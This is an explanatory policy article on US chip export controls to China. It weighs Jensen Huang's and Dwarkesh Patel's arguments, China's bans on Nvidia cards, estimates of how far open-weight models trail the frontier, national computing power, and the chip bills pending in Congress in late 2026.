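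The argument that export controls deprive Nvidia of research money is weak at present. Nvidia's net income in the October quarter was about nine times its research and development spending in the previous quarter. Its licensed chip sales to China made up about 2% of revenue. Losing those sales does not force Nvidia to cut research, though it might if demand elsewhere fell.

Beijing's ban on the RTX 5090D V2 shows that Huang's argument depends on China's government as well as Washington. Even when the US allows a sale, Chinese developers stay on CUDA only if Beijing lets them buy the product. The ban keeps out a card used by small companies and hobbyists, who are among the customers for whom Huang's point about switching costs is strongest, though they can still use CUDA on an RTX 5080.

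The ban also supports his argument that Nvidia's sales hold Chinese chipmakers back. If Chinese officials wanted to protect those companies, as the Financial Times reported, they presumably believe this too. American officials had used the same reasoning to defend sales of the H20.

### The case for withholding chips

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the opposite position in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He expected that AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips to build, and he argued that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. Patel defended a similar view against Huang. Put together, the argument is:

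1. Chinese AI companies have excellent researchers but are short of computing power.
2. With more chips they could train better models and run more copies of them.
3. The most capable models are dangerous in hostile hands, for example because they can find flaws in the software that American companies rely on.
4. China cannot make enough good chips of its own for at least several years.
5. Withholding American chips therefore gives the United States time to build the most capable models first and prepare its defences.

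Patel's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic first gave it to selected American companies so they could fix their software before others had access to anything similar. Patel also quoted Amodei, who compared chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang called such comparisons "lunacy".

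In Congress, supporters of restriction talk more about the Chinese military. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Both statements are in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

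The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has argued that large chip sales would shrink the US lead in computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The economist Noah Smith concluded in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that the controls were holding back Chinese AI (Smith, 2026).

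One of Huang's two main replies was that China already has enough computing power to do the things Patel fears, since it can connect many weaker chips and has plenty of electricity to run them. Later evidence partly supports him. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the group's research, describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. But Patel's argument allowed for China eventually gaining this ability. He wanted American companies to have it first and use the time to repair their software.

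Huang also replied that Chinese companies would simply buy more Huawei chips. Patel asked how that could be true if Nvidia would also win customers by offering something better. Both claims can be true, because people take a worse product when they have no choice. But if Nvidia's chips are better, buyers benefit from having them, and Patel wanted Huang to admit that this benefit is a drawback of selling them.

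The effect on China's supply of AI chips depends on how many Chinese chips each Nvidia chip would replace. Suppose Beijing lets in 200,000 H200s, the most that The Information expected in July. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies will make AI chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, and an H200 has the same computing speed as an H100. If companies bought the H200s on top of everything Chinese factories could produce, the new supply for 2026 would rise by about 18%. If the H200s instead replaced Chinese chips with the same total computing power, the supply would stay the same and Chinese chipmakers would lose the sales.

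Amodei's argument is strongest when imported chips add to China's total supply, and Huang's when they replace Chinese chips. In 2026 most imports would have added to the supply. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by late August, so a company that bought H200s instead left Ascends for another buyer. Imports could still have hurt Huawei by holding down its prices, and they would replace more Chinese chips once Chinese factories could meet demand.

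China's ban on the gaming card slightly reduced its access to computing power, which is what supporters of US chip export restrictions want. By the US measure of processing performance, 100,000 of the cards have about as much computing power as 30,000 H100s, though many of the cards were used only for games.

Beijing's selectiveness gives supporters of export controls a better argument. If China can admit American chips where it needs them most, as with the H200s for training, and block them where they compete with Huawei, it gets much of the benefit of the trade while the United States gets little of the influence Huang promises. The RTX Pro 5500 does not fit this pattern, because companies want it mainly for inference.

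Both men have money at stake. Mowshowitz warns in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang is promoting his company's interests and has been unreliable before. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Huang complained that the restrictions benefited "one company". These interests are a reason to check each man's factual claims, but they do not show which argument is right.

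### The claim that controls create rivals

A third argument is that the controls have already backfired. Huang told Patel that they had "accelerated" China's chip industry. On this view, Chinese AI companies had no reason to put up with the faults of Chinese chips while they could buy better ones from Nvidia. When the controls took those away, customers, money and engineers moved to Huawei and its competitors, helping them improve their chips, which they will eventually sell abroad. Huang pointed to Huawei's record year and to the number of Chinese chip companies that had gone public.

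But China was trying to build its own chip industry well before October 2022. The State Council published a national plan for it in June 2014, and that year the government set up an investment fund that raised about 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time). The Made in China 2025 plan followed in 2015. Cambricon was founded in 2016, and Huawei launched its first large Ascend chip for training in 2019. Some of the later work was a response to earlier American pressure, since the US put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, but the 2014 and 2015 plans came before that.

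This history shows that the Chinese government wanted a domestic industry, but not that Chinese companies would have bought its products. Nvidia still dominated the market for advanced chips before the controls tightened, so the biggest customers had not yet switched to domestic suppliers despite state funding. The controls probably sped up that switch, though nobody can say by how much.

US export controls include measures with opposite effects on Huawei. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China pushes Chinese buyers toward Huawei, while bans on selling chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limit what Huawei can make. Someone who accepts that the chip ban helped Huawei could therefore favour selling China more chips and fewer chipmaking machines.

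The May ban weakens the argument as a guide to future policy. Washington allowed the RTX 5090D V2, and Beijing kept it out anyway. Lifting the remaining US controls might not bring back the old market, because Beijing could continue to reserve part of it for Chinese chipmakers. Supporters of the argument can answer that the controls, and Washington's reversals on the H20, convinced Beijing to do this. If so, selling chips may no longer undo the damage the controls did.

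### Whether China needs the chips it refuses

In May, Jowi Morales of Tom's Hardware offered a different view, suggesting that the ban, together with the limits on the H200, might be Beijing's signal that China did not need America's weakened chips. Morales thought it could take years or decades to find out which side of the export debate was right. Whether Chinese companies still wanted the chips became clear within a few months.

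By the end of October, the asking price of H200 servers in China had roughly tripled in a year, and companies had ordered more than 6 million RTX Pro 5500s. They may have inflated those orders, but they would have had little reason to compete for a small supply of Nvidia chips if they had enough Chinese ones.

The shortage began before the ban. By 11 May, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to China. Commentators could not have known that number at the time, because Congress did not publish it until November.

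The Chinese government and Chinese companies have different interests in buying American chips. ByteDance needs to run its AI products this year and loses money or customers if it lacks chips. The government can accept slower growth at ByteDance now if it expects the country to be less dependent on American suppliers in five years. Individual companies have little reason to make that sacrifice. A refusal by the government therefore shows what it is willing to do without, which may differ from what companies need.

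The companies' demand for Nvidia's chips is also limited as evidence, because they might want the chips for being easier to program, as Huang says, and still manage with Huawei's at a higher cost. The government seems to have moved some way towards the companies' position by September, when it considered approving the RTX Pro 5500. In May it had probably judged how much of a shortage Chinese AI companies could stand, and it changed its mind as the shortage got worse.

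### How far behind Chinese AI is

Researchers usually measure the gap between two groups of models in months, by taking the best score in the trailing group and finding when the leading group first reached it. Most available figures compare open-weight (downloadable) models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this comparison is a rough measure of the gap between the countries.

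Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight and closed models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its own index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

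*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall benchmark scores | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
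| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between results on public and private tests is a reason to distrust the smallest estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. If open-weight developers do this more than others, public benchmarks make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. The results may also differ because the two groups of tests measure different skills.

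None of the figures covers every model in either country. The true gap may be smaller if Chinese companies have closed models that are better than their open ones, or larger if American companies have stronger models that they have not released, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. The scores also do not measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Patel stressed this point, because a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. A Chinese model could be three months behind in quality while a chip shortage kept most potential users from running it.

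### How much computing power each country has

Good estimates of national computing power are scarce, and the two given on the podcast differ widely. Patel said China had a tenth of the computing power of the United States, citing unnamed estimates based on China's older manufacturing technology. Huang said the United States had a hundred times as much as anywhere else. Neither explained how his figure was calculated. Huang also called China's computing power "enormous" in the same conversation, which is hard to reconcile with his figure.

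*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) gives a more systematic estimate, based on a count of known AI supercomputers. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of their total computing power and China had 15%, a ratio of about five to one. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, and Chinese companies have good reasons to keep their systems secret. The estimate is also more than a year and a half old.

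Current production gives a larger ratio. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, about 21 times the output its figures imply for all Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia sells around the world, and the figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the ratio does not compare the two countries directly. Chinese companies also have older Nvidia chips and smuggled ones, and rent others abroad. But the gap in new chips suggests that the American lead in total computing power has been growing since 2025.

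### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

A gap of three or seven months does not show whether the controls work, because no one can observe how large the gap would have been without them. The controls also changed almost every year, and stockpiles, smuggling and rented computers weakened their effect. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Opponents of the controls can point out that this was more than two years after they began. Supporters can reply that DeepSeek had trained its models on H800s, which Nvidia could sell until October 2023, so the tighter rules had not yet had their full effect.

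Chips are also only one of the things that make a model good. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable in the world. For comparison, an H200 might reach 40% of its rated 16-bit speed in training:

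10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) = about 250 billion seconds, or 2.9 million days on one chip

A company with 10,000 H200s, about as many as ByteDance and Tencent had each received by August, would need around 290 days. With the 75,000 chips in a typical US licence, it would need 39 days. So the controls slow a single training run of this size but do not prevent China's largest companies from completing one.

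Algorithmic progress also makes it hard to convert a shortage of chips into a delay. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a Chinese company had a tenth of an American rival's computing power and the same algorithms, the delay until better algorithms made up the difference would be:

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.3 years, or about 15 months

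The measured gaps are much shorter. By the same formula, a delay of three to seven months corresponds to having two-thirds to one-third of the rival's computing power. Chinese companies may be concentrating their chips on a few important models, or their algorithms may be better. They can also train their models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation. The calculation does not distinguish between these explanations, and it assumes that new algorithms reach both countries at once, although companies keep many of them secret.

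Huang argued that chip controls could not hold China back, because algorithms are important and China has so many good researchers. Kaplan does not go that far, and calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers have to run many experiments to discover better algorithms. A chip shortage could therefore slow Chinese progress mainly by reducing the number of experiments, and the size of any one training run would not show this.

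According to Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, twice as far as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips and also designs its own, so access to chips is not enough to produce a leading model. But Amazon may have put less effort into its open model than Moonshot did.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and criticises simple predictions that China is certain to catch up. A company that gives its models away needs another way to pay for new ones. If Chinese developers fall behind because they lack this funding, the gap will grow whatever happens to the export controls.

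### Chip bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress was close to tightening the controls by law. In July, lawmakers had moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed different versions of the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares them.

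The Huang scandal then increased the pressure. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was developing a consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Scott first backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which describes the three bills, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed.

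| Bill | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Tells the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips |
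| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; gives allies 150 days to adopt matching controls |

During negotiations, lawmakers softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission. A remote access bill that lawmakers were also promoting in November is not on the December list, but the AI Overwatch Act now covers the subject.

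The measures were not yet law. Negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill by 4 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign it because he wants the military spending. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

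Lawmakers have removed a chip measure from a defence bill before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied against the Gain AI Act, a similar proposal by the Republican senator Jim Banks. At the December hearing, Banks accused Huang of spending $5 million lobbying against his bill and now saying he supported it. Huang also acknowledged that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee has asked Lutnick to testify on 17 December and authorised a subpoena in case he refuses.

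A US law requiring chip tracking could make Beijing more reluctant to buy American chips, including those that Washington still allowed. Chinese regulators cited American tracking proposals when they objected to the H20 in 2025, and a law would give them a stronger argument.

The final wording will also determine whether the law covers Nvidia's workstation and gaming cards. The RTX Pro 5500 uses the Blackwell design but is far less powerful than Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, so it could remain legal if the law defines "Blackwell-class" by performance. A definition based on chip design could stop the Chinese orders for the card and would also cover gaming cards such as the RTX 5080.
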